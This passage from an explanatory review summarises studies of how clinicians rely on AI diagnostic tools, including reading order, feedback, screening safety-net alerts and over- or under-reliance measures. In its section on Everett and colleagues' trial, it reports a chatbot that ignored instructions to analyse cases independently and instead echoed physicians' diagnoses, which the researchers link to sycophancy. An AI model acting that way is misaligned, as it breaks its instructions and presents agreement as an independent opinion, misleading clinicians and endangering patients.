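Chen and colleagues also took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' diagnoses, using their stated confidence to break ties. Voting helps when readers make different mistakes, because the majority can outvote each reader's errors. In the first round, the vote of unaided diagnoses was right on 68.0% of scans, the vote of assisted diagnoses on 73.3%, and the AI on 69.3%. In the second round, the assisted vote was right on 75.0% and the AI on 76.0%.

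The vote's advantage in the first round was three scans out of 75. The researchers report it as statistically significant, but their test drew samples of 400 from those 75 scans, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Even in the most favourable case, where the vote corrected three of the AI's errors and introduced none, chance alone would produce a three-to-nothing split in the vote's favour one time in eight. A hospital would also need eight radiologists to read every scan, which is hardly practical.

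### Feedback after every case

Case-by-case feedback can improve clinicians' sense of when they are right, at least in the short term. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports a trial without AI in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, to learn whether each answer was right, or to learn this along with an explanation of the correct diagnosis. All then diagnosed 10 more X-rays without feedback.

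On those ten, confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those who had learned only their results, and 19% among those who had also received explanations. Even in the best group, then, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Interns who know when they are unsure could use that to decide when to defer to an AI, but it is unclear from the trial whether those who received feedback had become better at judging their own certainty or just better at reading X-rays.

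#### Learning which adviser to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how feedback affects people's reliance on an AI adviser, although the participants were not clinicians. They answered reasoning questions and discussed some of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

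Feedback was therefore very useful for telling a good adviser from a bad one, but less useful for judging individual answers. In the first experiment, 123 students each had four conversations with a chatbot that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and they received feedback after each conversation. On a fifth question, one that the student was unsure about, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. Even the chatbot that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of its students.

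Across all three groups, students switched 76% of the time when the chatbot's answer to the fifth question was right (a RAIR of 76%) and 82% of the time when it was wrong (an RSR of 18%). The two measures add up to 94%, slightly worse than the 100% expected from switching at random. The students' accuracy on this question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

Specialists have more knowledge to check an argument against than these students did. But it is much harder to tell a diagnostic tool with 85% accuracy from one with 75% accuracy than to tell a perfect chatbot from a very poor one.

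#### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Physicians can also fail to learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

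The labels were worthless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 out of 100 for both groups. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

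The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received an effective drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups.

This doesn't fully explain the result. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so recovery rates did not support the labels. The physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest, when the correct answer was zero.

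The experiments concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. Every physician received feedback, so we can't tell whether physicians without it would have done even worse. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable for physicians who knew nothing else about the disease. But the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by the end, and diagnosticians rarely get such prompt and complete feedback.

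### Missing and one-sided outcomes

Physicians often get no feedback on whether their diagnoses were right (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*). A patient may go to another hospital, or recover without anyone confirming the cause. A missed cancer may be discovered only years later.

Without feedback, people may accept less advice over time, even when it is good. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues on personal finance decisions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of an AI's advice as the task went on, although the advice was always sound. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort participants had to make to repeatedly weigh the advice against their own opinions.

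Clinicians also learn the outcomes of some cases much more often than others. If a radiologist suspects cancer on a scan the AI didn't flag, the patient will usually have further tests, and the radiologist can find out whether the suspicion was correct. If the AI flags a possible cancer and the radiologist dismisses it, the patient goes home without further tests. Unless a cancer appears later, the hospital's records will show a healthy patient and a false alarm by the AI.

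A results page based only on biopsies would be badly misleading. If patients have biopsies only when the radiologist decides to investigate, every cancer on the page is one that the radiologist acted on, so the radiologist's sensitivity appears to be 100%. The page could include cancers that the AI missed, but not cancers that the AI marked and the radiologist dismissed. This would encourage radiologists to rely too little on the AI. The remedy is to follow up dismissed flags, which is also necessary for calculating local predictive values. This could involve matching patients' names to a cancer registry or asking a second radiologist to review a sample.

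Radiologists learn something about an AI's reliability from daily use. Those interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong described rechecking its typical errors and moving faster where it was reliable, and one with 14 years' experience said that over time "you become more accepting". They can learn this way about errors that are obvious on the image, such as a mark on a normal blood vessel, but not about tumours that both they and the AI missed. They might also become more accepting out of habit, even if the AI isn't accurate enough to justify it.

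### How long a screening radiologist would have to wait

Suppose that a hospital overcame these problems and learned whether each woman it screened had cancer. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with six cancers per 1,000, sees 30 cancers. In the earlier screening example, the radiologist found 80% of cancers and the AI 90%. At those rates, the radiologist would find 24 of the 30 and the AI 27, so the year's evidence that the AI is better at finding cancer would be a difference of three cases.

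Chance could easily hide a difference this small. If the radiologist's errors and the AI's are independent, only about eight of the 30 cancers would be found by one and missed by the other, five or six of them found by the AI and two or three by the radiologist. In about 18% of years, the AI would find no more cancers than the radiologist. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically, the radiologist would need results on about 200 cancers, which would take nearly seven years. The hospital would probably have updated or replaced the AI by then.

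Radiologists could learn about false alarms much sooner than about missed cancers. In the same example, the radiologist's specificity is 90% and the AI's is 95%, so the radiologist would wrongly flag 497 healthy women a year and the AI about 249. Detecting this difference would take results on around 440 healthy women, or about a month of the radiologist's mammograms. A monthly report could therefore show whether the radiologist or the AI raises fewer false alarms, but not which misses fewer cancers, the more serious error.

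Ten radiologists with this workload would together see 200 cancers in about eight months. But their pooled result would describe the average radiologist, and the range of scores in the prostate study suggests that individuals differ. Radiologists could instead get individual results within weeks by reading a test set of past mammograms with known outcomes. As with other enriched sets, though, the results wouldn't show how often to believe a flag in the clinic.

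### Auditing decisions without waiting for outcomes

Hospitals already give clinicians feedback on other parts of their work, such as how many scans they order. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* pooled 11 randomised trials covering 4,311 clinicians or practices. Feedback reduced orders by 1.5 per 1,000 patients. Orders were 3.2% more likely to be appropriate, but the confidence interval ran from −1.5% to 7.7%, so the difference may be due to chance. Feedback on AI use could likewise change how often clinicians follow a model without making them better at judging when to follow it.

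Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, gave its clinicians feedback on whether they acted on an AI's warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda used AI Consult, a tool that reviews a clinician's decisions and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, or how often clinicians left the problem behind a red alert unresolved.

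In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. They then took several steps to get clinicians to act on them, including weekly coaching by colleagues, and the rate fell substantially. Because they introduced these measures together, the effect of the coaching alone is unknown.

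Penda could calculate this rate without waiting for patients' outcomes, but it counts every unheeded red alert against the clinician, even if the clinician was right to ignore it. The staff's review makes it likely that the lower rate reflected less under-reliance, but clinicians could also have lowered it by obeying every alert. To help clinicians become more selective, the coaches could review a sample of heeded and unheeded alerts each week and tell each clinician which ones were correct.

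## Recording a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer

Hospitals can also introduce commitment-first reading without knowing any patient's outcome. In a radiology department, it would go like this:

1. The radiologist opens the scan with the AI's output hidden and searches the whole image.
2. The radiologist records a diagnosis, and perhaps a level of confidence, which the software saves.
3. The software displays the AI's output.
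4. If the output differs from the diagnosis, the radiologist looks again at the relevant part of the image.
5. The radiologist keeps or changes the diagnosis, and the software stores the final answer next to the first.

In AI-first reading, the radiologist records only one answer, and from the start the AI's marks draw attention to some areas of the scan and away from others.

Commitment-first reading depends on clinicians giving a sincere first answer. A radiologist in a hurry could enter "normal" on every scan to see the AI's output sooner, and would then see the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis.

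### How committing first could help or harm

Recording a diagnosis first keeps the clinician's judgment independent of the AI's. This matters most when the AI is wrong, as with the unmarked cancers in Taib and colleagues' study. Disagreement also becomes more informative, because it means two separate readings of the case led to different answers. This should raise RSR.

But clinicians who have recorded a diagnosis may defend it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision: they have already put effort into it, they look for evidence that supports it, and they tend to feel more regret after reversing it, even if the reversal improved the outcome. A physician who has just typed "pneumonia" may therefore dismiss the AI's suggestion of heart failure as an error. This should lower RAIR.

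In the earlier worked example, where the clinician alone is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%, each percentage point of RAIR adds 0.24 points of accuracy and each point of RSR adds 0.14. Suppose that recording a diagnosis first makes clinicians ten percentage points less likely to switch, whether or not the AI is right. They would lose 2.4 points of accuracy by correcting fewer of their mistakes and regain only 1.4 by abandoning fewer correct answers, a net loss of 1 point. For accuracy to stay the same, RSR would have to rise by about 1.7 points for every point that RAIR fell.

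A fall in over-reliance alone therefore doesn't show that recording a diagnosis first improves judgment. Researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR when clinicians see the AI's answer first, but they can compare how often final answers match the AI's when it is right and when it is wrong. If one order helps clinicians tell good advice from bad, the gap between these two rates should be wider under that order.

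### Following right and wrong advice

Early evidence for committing first came from a study of people without medical training. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", a group of techniques that make people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer. These include asking for a decision first, offering the AI's help only on request, and making people wait for it. According to a summary by Fogliato and colleagues, people who had to decide first relied less on wrong advice. But of two other lay experiments they cite, one found that deciding first improved performance only marginally, and the other found no difference between deciding before and after seeing the AI's answer.

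Fogliato and colleagues then compared the orders among 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers. The majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists served as the correct answer.

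AI-first radiologists marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the commitment-first group. The flag seems to have influenced the AI-first group beyond the effect of the score. Findings that scored just under 60% should be much like those that scored just over it, but AI-first radiologists marked 20% of findings with scores of 55–59% as present and 48% of those with scores of 60–65%. In the commitment-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. Those radiologists hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the AI's output, so most of their 15-point increase probably came from differences between the findings themselves. The AI-first group's increase was 13 points larger, which is a rough estimate of how much the flag swayed them.

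For the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable, the paper reports accuracy separately for right and wrong AI output. Each finding is either present or absent, so these figures also show how often the radiologists agreed with the AI:

| Final answer agreed with the AI | AI-first | Commitment-first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
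| When the AI was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| Gap | 58 points | 60 points |

The AI-first group agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, by almost the same margin. Reading order seems to have changed how willing the radiologists were to follow the AI, with little effect on their ability to tell when it was right. The standard errors are one to four percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in either group. At these agreement rates, AI-first reading would be more accurate if the AI was wrong on fewer than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings.

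When AI-first radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the commitment-first group. They seem to have treated disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt, which is a sensible use of a second reading. Their extra agreement with the AI came mostly from non-critical findings. They marked 76% of the non-critical findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% in the commitment-first group, whereas the rates for critical findings were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs confirmation.

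#### Planted errors in mammograms

A 2026 study led by Pesapane appears to compare showing radiologists the AI's answer first with having them answer first. AuntMinnieEurope reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced its output. The researchers had shifted the AI's BI-RADS category by one step in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw the AI's category first, and gave up a correct answer for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they had answered first.

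A difference of four readings could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The two rates also use the two different definitions of over-reliance described earlier. Only the commitment-first rate excludes wrong answers that the radiologists would have given unaided. Its denominator is still all 180 readings, including those where the first answer was already wrong. Unaided, the radiologists were right in 86% of the cases with unaltered advice. If their first answers here were right equally often, about 155 were correct and the radiologists gave up 39% of those, for an RSR of about 61%.

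Recording a diagnosis first therefore did not make these radiologists immune to wrong advice, and it may not have protected them at all. But the planted errors were small, and radiologists often differ by one BI-RADS category, so moving one step towards the AI may have seemed a reasonable compromise. The reported rates cover only wrong advice, so they can't show whether either order made the radiologists better at telling right advice from wrong.

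#### Physicians who count as deferential

The largest recent study of whether physicians should see an AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports on 153 primary care physicians who each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs, with an AI that was right in about 79% of cases. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to one of the two orders, and to see the AI's diagnosis either alone or with a heatmap, similar cases or a language model's written explanation.

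The researchers called physicians "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, says that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it".

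The preprint's statistics are less clear. Adjusted for differences between the physicians, the increase was 12 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 29). When only the diagnosis was shown, the two orders gave practically the same result, and the differences for the other two formats could also be due to chance. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each had about 19 physicians, so the unadjusted increase of 19 percentage points amounts to about four people.

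The definition of deference also works poorly for such a difficult task. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and most physicians saw two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. At that accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would have had a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and so being counted as deferential. A fairer test would count how often physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

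Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, and they attribute this to medical expertise. Expertise may have helped, since medical students were more often deferential. But the physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few correct answers to abandon, and the result is weak evidence that they can resist wrong advice.

### Which order gives better diagnoses

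In 2015, Kostopoulou and colleagues gave general practitioners lists of possible diagnoses for simulated patients. Practitioners who received the list before they began gathering information diagnosed more accurately than those who had no list, but those who received it after giving their own diagnosis did not measurably improve.

More recent results also slightly favor showing the AI's answer first. In the skin study, physicians who saw the AI's answer first had a final accuracy two points higher (confidence interval −5 to 9). The veterinary radiologists were right on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 90% in the commitment-first group. Both AIs were more accurate than the people using them, so if order changes only the willingness to follow advice, we would expect AI-first reading to have a small advantage.

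#### A chatbot as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the trial of a customised GPT described earlier, and it compared the two orders. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the chatbot and could use its analysis from the start. The 43 in the commitment-first group worked out their own answers with their usual reference works, then pasted in the case and those answers. The chatbot was supposed to analyse the case independently before commenting on their answers, and the physicians then kept or revised them.

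The AI-first group scored higher overall, 85% against 82%, with an adjusted difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial had enough cases to detect a ten-point difference but not one this small.

The 75% score without AI came from the commitment-first group's own first answers. The rise to 82% after these physicians saw the chatbot's analysis therefore includes any benefit of thinking about a case twice. The gap between 75% and 85% is between different groups of physicians, who may have differed in ability. The 75% baseline is plausible, since physicians without AI had a median score of 74% on the same cases in Goh and colleagues' trial.

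Answering a second time probably explains little of the improvement. In the skin study, the AI-first physicians also answered twice, the second time with the AI's output hidden, and their accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. But these physicians had already considered the AI's answer, so they may have had less to reconsider than physicians who had first worked alone.

The paper reports the chatbot's own score as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. Most likely, 87% is the mean and 90% is the rounded median. The physicians' scores are means, so they should be compared with the 87% figure. On that basis, the AI-first group scored about two points below the chatbot and the commitment-first group about five points below.

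The AI-first group had a clearer advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. It scored 8.9 points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so chance is a more serious possibility than the interval alone suggests. The groups scored nearly the same on evidence for and against each diagnosis.

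Physicians who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the chatbot's analysis still benefited from it. Their score on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12. The counts don't show whether the chatbot's advice was right in each case, so a physician whose score fell may have followed wrong advice or misunderstood good advice.

### When the model has read the clinician's answer

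The physicians who committed to an answer first did worse on actionable decisions, possibly because they defended that answer. Another possible reason is that their chatbot, having read their answers, gave them less useful advice.

Everett and colleagues examined this in a sample of 58 chatbot analyses of two of the cases, 29 from each group. They checked whether the commitment-first physicians' initial diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's supposedly independent list. All three diagnoses appeared in 48% of lists when the chatbot had read them beforehand, compared with 3% when it had read only the case. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of analyses, respectively.

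The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not. They link this failure to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

This contamination undoes the main benefit of committing first. Suppose a physician wrongly suspects a lung infection, and the chatbot includes it in its list because the physician mentioned it. The list looks like a second opinion in favour of infection, but it partly repeats the physician's own. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists already tend to treat an AI's output as more independent of their own evidence than it is. The same mistake would do more harm with a chatbot that has read their diagnosis.

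The contamination may not have made the advice worse. A list of five diagnoses can include all three of the physician's suggestions and still rank the correct diagnosis first. The researchers scored the chatbot's analyses only in the AI-first group, so the accuracy of the advice it gave after seeing a physician's answer is unknown.

Hospitals can avoid the problem by storing the physician's answer outside the conversation. The software would send the model only the case, save its analysis, and share the physician's answer later if the physician wants a comparison. Some participants accidentally did part of this when they pasted in the case without their answers. They were among the six of 43 physicians in the commitment-first group who did not follow the procedure in every case.

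An image classifier that receives only the scan does not have this problem, because the radiologist's recorded diagnosis cannot affect its output. Studies in which clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing a classifier's output may therefore be a poor guide to how well the practice works with chatbots.

### Why order matters more in some tasks than in others

Studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. The general practitioners in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study had to decide what to ask their simulated patients. Seeing a list of possible diagnoses at the start could prompt a useful question, but by the end they had finished gathering information. A radiologist has the whole scan from the beginning, so an early suggestion can't lead to new information in this way, although it can direct attention to a particular area.

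AI advice given early may be most useful in a consultation, where failing to ask one question can lead the clinician to rule out the right diagnosis. The danger is greatest in a visual search, because a radiologist may stop looking after checking the AI's marks. A list of possible diagnoses leaves the clinician more to decide than a single diagnosis does, but it doesn't always protect against overreliance.

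In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed 101 US radiologists GPT-4's answers in different formats. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five diagnoses and the top one was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. When it gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists repeated it in 25% to 31% of cases. The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so some of them may have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone, and GPT-4 was not always wrong on the same cases in each format. Even so, the differences between formats are far larger than the few percentage points between the two reading orders in Fogliato and colleagues' study.

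Pesapane's mammography study found a similar pattern. With heatmaps, the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's answer first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they recorded their own diagnosis first. The heatmaps always came in the last phase, so practice with the cases may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's coverage of the study doesn't report whether the radiologists also rejected more correct advice.

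#### What it takes to change an answer

The effect of recording a diagnosis first also depends on what happens after the AI's answer appears. The veterinary radiologists changed only about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' pooled studies switched in 28% of disagreements, and the prostate radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study switched in 20.4%. To change an answer, the veterinary radiologists would have had to reopen the 33-finding checklist they had just finished for that X-ray, and they often spent little time on the AI's output.

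In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the physicians had to keep or revise their answers after reading comments on them. A third of the group that answered first sent the model nothing except the case and their answers, but all of them still changed something. Clinicians may find it harder to defend a first answer against specific criticism than against a flag with no explanation. No study has tested this by giving some clinicians the criticism and others only the model's diagnosis.

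Clinicians can also change their answers for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, their reasons were fairly evenly mixed: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than their own judgment, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

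Residents who change the category only because they trust the AI will be wrong whenever it is. If they look at the image again first, they can reject a mark that turns out to be a normal blood vessel. Software could encourage this by asking them to point to the feature that changed their mind, though that would add a step even when the AI is right.

#### Compulsory or optional advice

Hospitals that have clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer must also decide whether to require them to look at it afterwards. If looking is optional, clinicians will probably do so only when they feel unsure. This saves time and spares them wrong advice on cases they have already diagnosed correctly, but they also miss advice that would correct a mistake they feel confident about.

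Optional consultation would work well if clinicians knew when they were likely to be wrong. But if their confidence predicted their accuracy as poorly as it did for the Dutch interns described earlier, asking for help only when unsure would leave many errors uncorrected.

If clinicians must always consult the AI after recording a diagnosis, its output may correct a wrong diagnosis, but it may also lead them to abandon a right one. Compulsory consultation is better than optional consultation when the AI is right in most of its disagreements with clinicians, provided that they do more than glance at the output.

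### Time and effort

Committing to a diagnosis first should take longer because the clinician considers each case twice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the average time per case was 688 seconds in the commitment-first group and 631 seconds in the AI-first group, but the 57-second difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who did not always follow the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant. All six were in the commitment-first group, so excluding them makes the two groups less comparable.

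A delay of 57 to 92 seconds per patient would add 19 to 31 minutes to the day of a physician who consulted a chatbot about 20 patients. Few physicians would use a chatbot for every patient, and the trial's cases were probably more complex than most consultations.

The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they committed to a diagnosis first. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds in the commitment-first group and 152 seconds in the AI-first group, and the averages were nearly identical. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. The commitment-first radiologists still felt that the AI did little to speed them up, rating its effect at 2.5 out of 7, while the AI-first group rated it at 4.2. They found its output useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, although this difference could be due to chance.

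These impressions matter because clinicians who find a protocol tedious may stop using the tool or stop giving sincere first answers. Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping AI-first reading but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding. This would require effort in fewer cases, but it would also make overruling the AI more work than accepting its answer, which could increase over-reliance.

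Commitment-first reading also reduces the time that AI could save. A radiologist who must read every scan in full before seeing the output can't move quickly through those the AI classifies as normal. In screening, ten extra seconds on each of 5,000 mammograms a year would add up to about 14 hours.

In return, the hospital gets a record of first answers, from which it can calculate RAIR and RSR once it knows the correct diagnoses. It could collect much of this information with less effort by requiring a first answer on a random tenth of cases. It would learn how clinicians treat advice after committing to a diagnosis, but clinicians might treat advice differently in the other nine-tenths of cases, where they see the AI's answer first.

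## Alerts at disagreement, withheld advice and division of cases

When clinicians consult an AI on every case, most of its output only confirms what they have already decided, and some of it misleads them. Hospitals can instead limit the output to cases where it is likely to help. Software can alert clinicians only when the AI strongly disagrees with them, hide advice likely to mislead them, or send some cases to the AI alone.

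### A safety net in German breast screening

The main evidence from routine care comes from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. For each mammogram, the radiologists could choose between their usual software and an AI-supported viewer from Vara, a company that employs some of the paper's authors.

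Vara's AI classifies only the mammograms it is confident about. It tags the least suspicious 57% as "normal", and radiologists see this tag in their worklist before they open the case. It also flags the most suspicious 1.5%, but radiologists don't see this flag at first. If a radiologist reads one of these mammograms as normal, the "safety net" displays an alert and marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist either changes the reading or rejects the alert. The AI leaves the remaining 42% unclassified.

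The safety net is a form of commitment-first reading that interrupts the radiologist only when the AI strongly disagrees. It is meant to catch cancers that the radiologist has overlooked.

In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. The table follows the 260,739 women in this group:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI found the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
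| A radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman had a recall | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

The alerts were rare enough for radiologists to take each one seriously. At the rate in PRAIM, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year in the viewer would see about 30 alerts, compared with about 275 flags in the earlier screening example. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the highly suspicious mammograms and 30 seconds on those for which the AI gave no assessment.

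Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have found some of them. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and doesn't always become dangerous, so not all of these women will have benefited from the diagnosis.

#### The rejected alerts

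The number of cancers found after accepted alerts doesn't show whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Most of the women whose alerts were rejected would have had no further tests. The radiologists missed about 12 cancers if 1% of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, which would be an excellent result alongside the 204 cancers they found, but about 116 if 10% did. The same uncertainty applies to the 536 accepted alerts that did not lead to a recall. The researchers plan to look for later cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

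The Swedish trial in which consensus panels recalled few of the women flagged by AI gives some reason to suspect under-reliance. According to AuntMinnie, cancer was found in 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone, but in only 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist. The panels evidently needed stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags, so they could probably have recalled more of these women before the share with cancer fell to 3.4%. However, the trial's researchers point out that the signs of cancer on those mammograms may have been harder for a radiologist to see, so the panels may not have distrusted the AI.

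#### Comparing women screened with and without AI

The radiologists' choice of viewer makes it difficult to compare the AI group with the control group. The worklist showed which mammograms were tagged "normal", and some radiologists read those in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had annotated the images in the same software. As a result, 59% of mammograms in the AI group had the tag, compared with 53% in the control group, which therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious cases.

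Before any correction for this, the cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the mammogram, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, or 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The unadjusted recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, but the adjusted rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 against 38.3.

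The benefit therefore depends heavily on the adjustment. The researchers tested their method on a sham intervention and found a difference of only 0.8%, which is reassuring, although the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The adjustment also treated all untagged mammograms alike. The AI had rated 3.7% of these as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may still have had slightly more cancers to find. This gap could be explained by differences between the teams of radiologists, which the researchers did take into account.

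#### The risk of a reassuring tag

The "normal" tag appears before the radiologist has looked at the mammogram, so it could cause the kind of over-reliance that Taib and colleagues observed. Radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on tagged mammograms. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group.

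This difference is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists in the AI group were no less willing to act on tagged mammograms. They recalled 1.2% of these women, compared with 1.1% in the control group. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, they found far more, 204, after alerts.

### Alerts before the radiologist has read the scan

The timing of an alert also affects what a hospital can learn from it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists to study a US health system's use of AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a heatmap of the suspicious area. This reduces the risk that an urgent case waits too long, but the radiologist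 sees the AI's result before forming an opinion.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right or started checking them less carefully. The researchers can't tell which, because they have no record of what the radiologists would have diagnosed without the alert. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

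### When the AI gives the first opinion

In another protocol, the AI reads the mammogram first and a radiologist checks its work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. On each case, they saw boxes that either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI had drawn around any suspicious areas. They could keep, delete or add boxes, and their decision was final. The researchers randomised who gave the first opinion and whether the second reader knew its source.

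The second readers were right in 85.0% of readings after a human first opinion and 80.8% after one from the AI. They caught 90.7% of cancers after a human opinion and 85.2% after the AI's. The AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, not 80.8% as the paper's abstract states. It was about as sensitive as the human first readers but raised many more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% against 84.5%.

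The result reversed when the researchers compared AI and human first opinions that were equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were then about twice as high after an AI opinion as after a human one (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers correcting more of the AI's false alarms.

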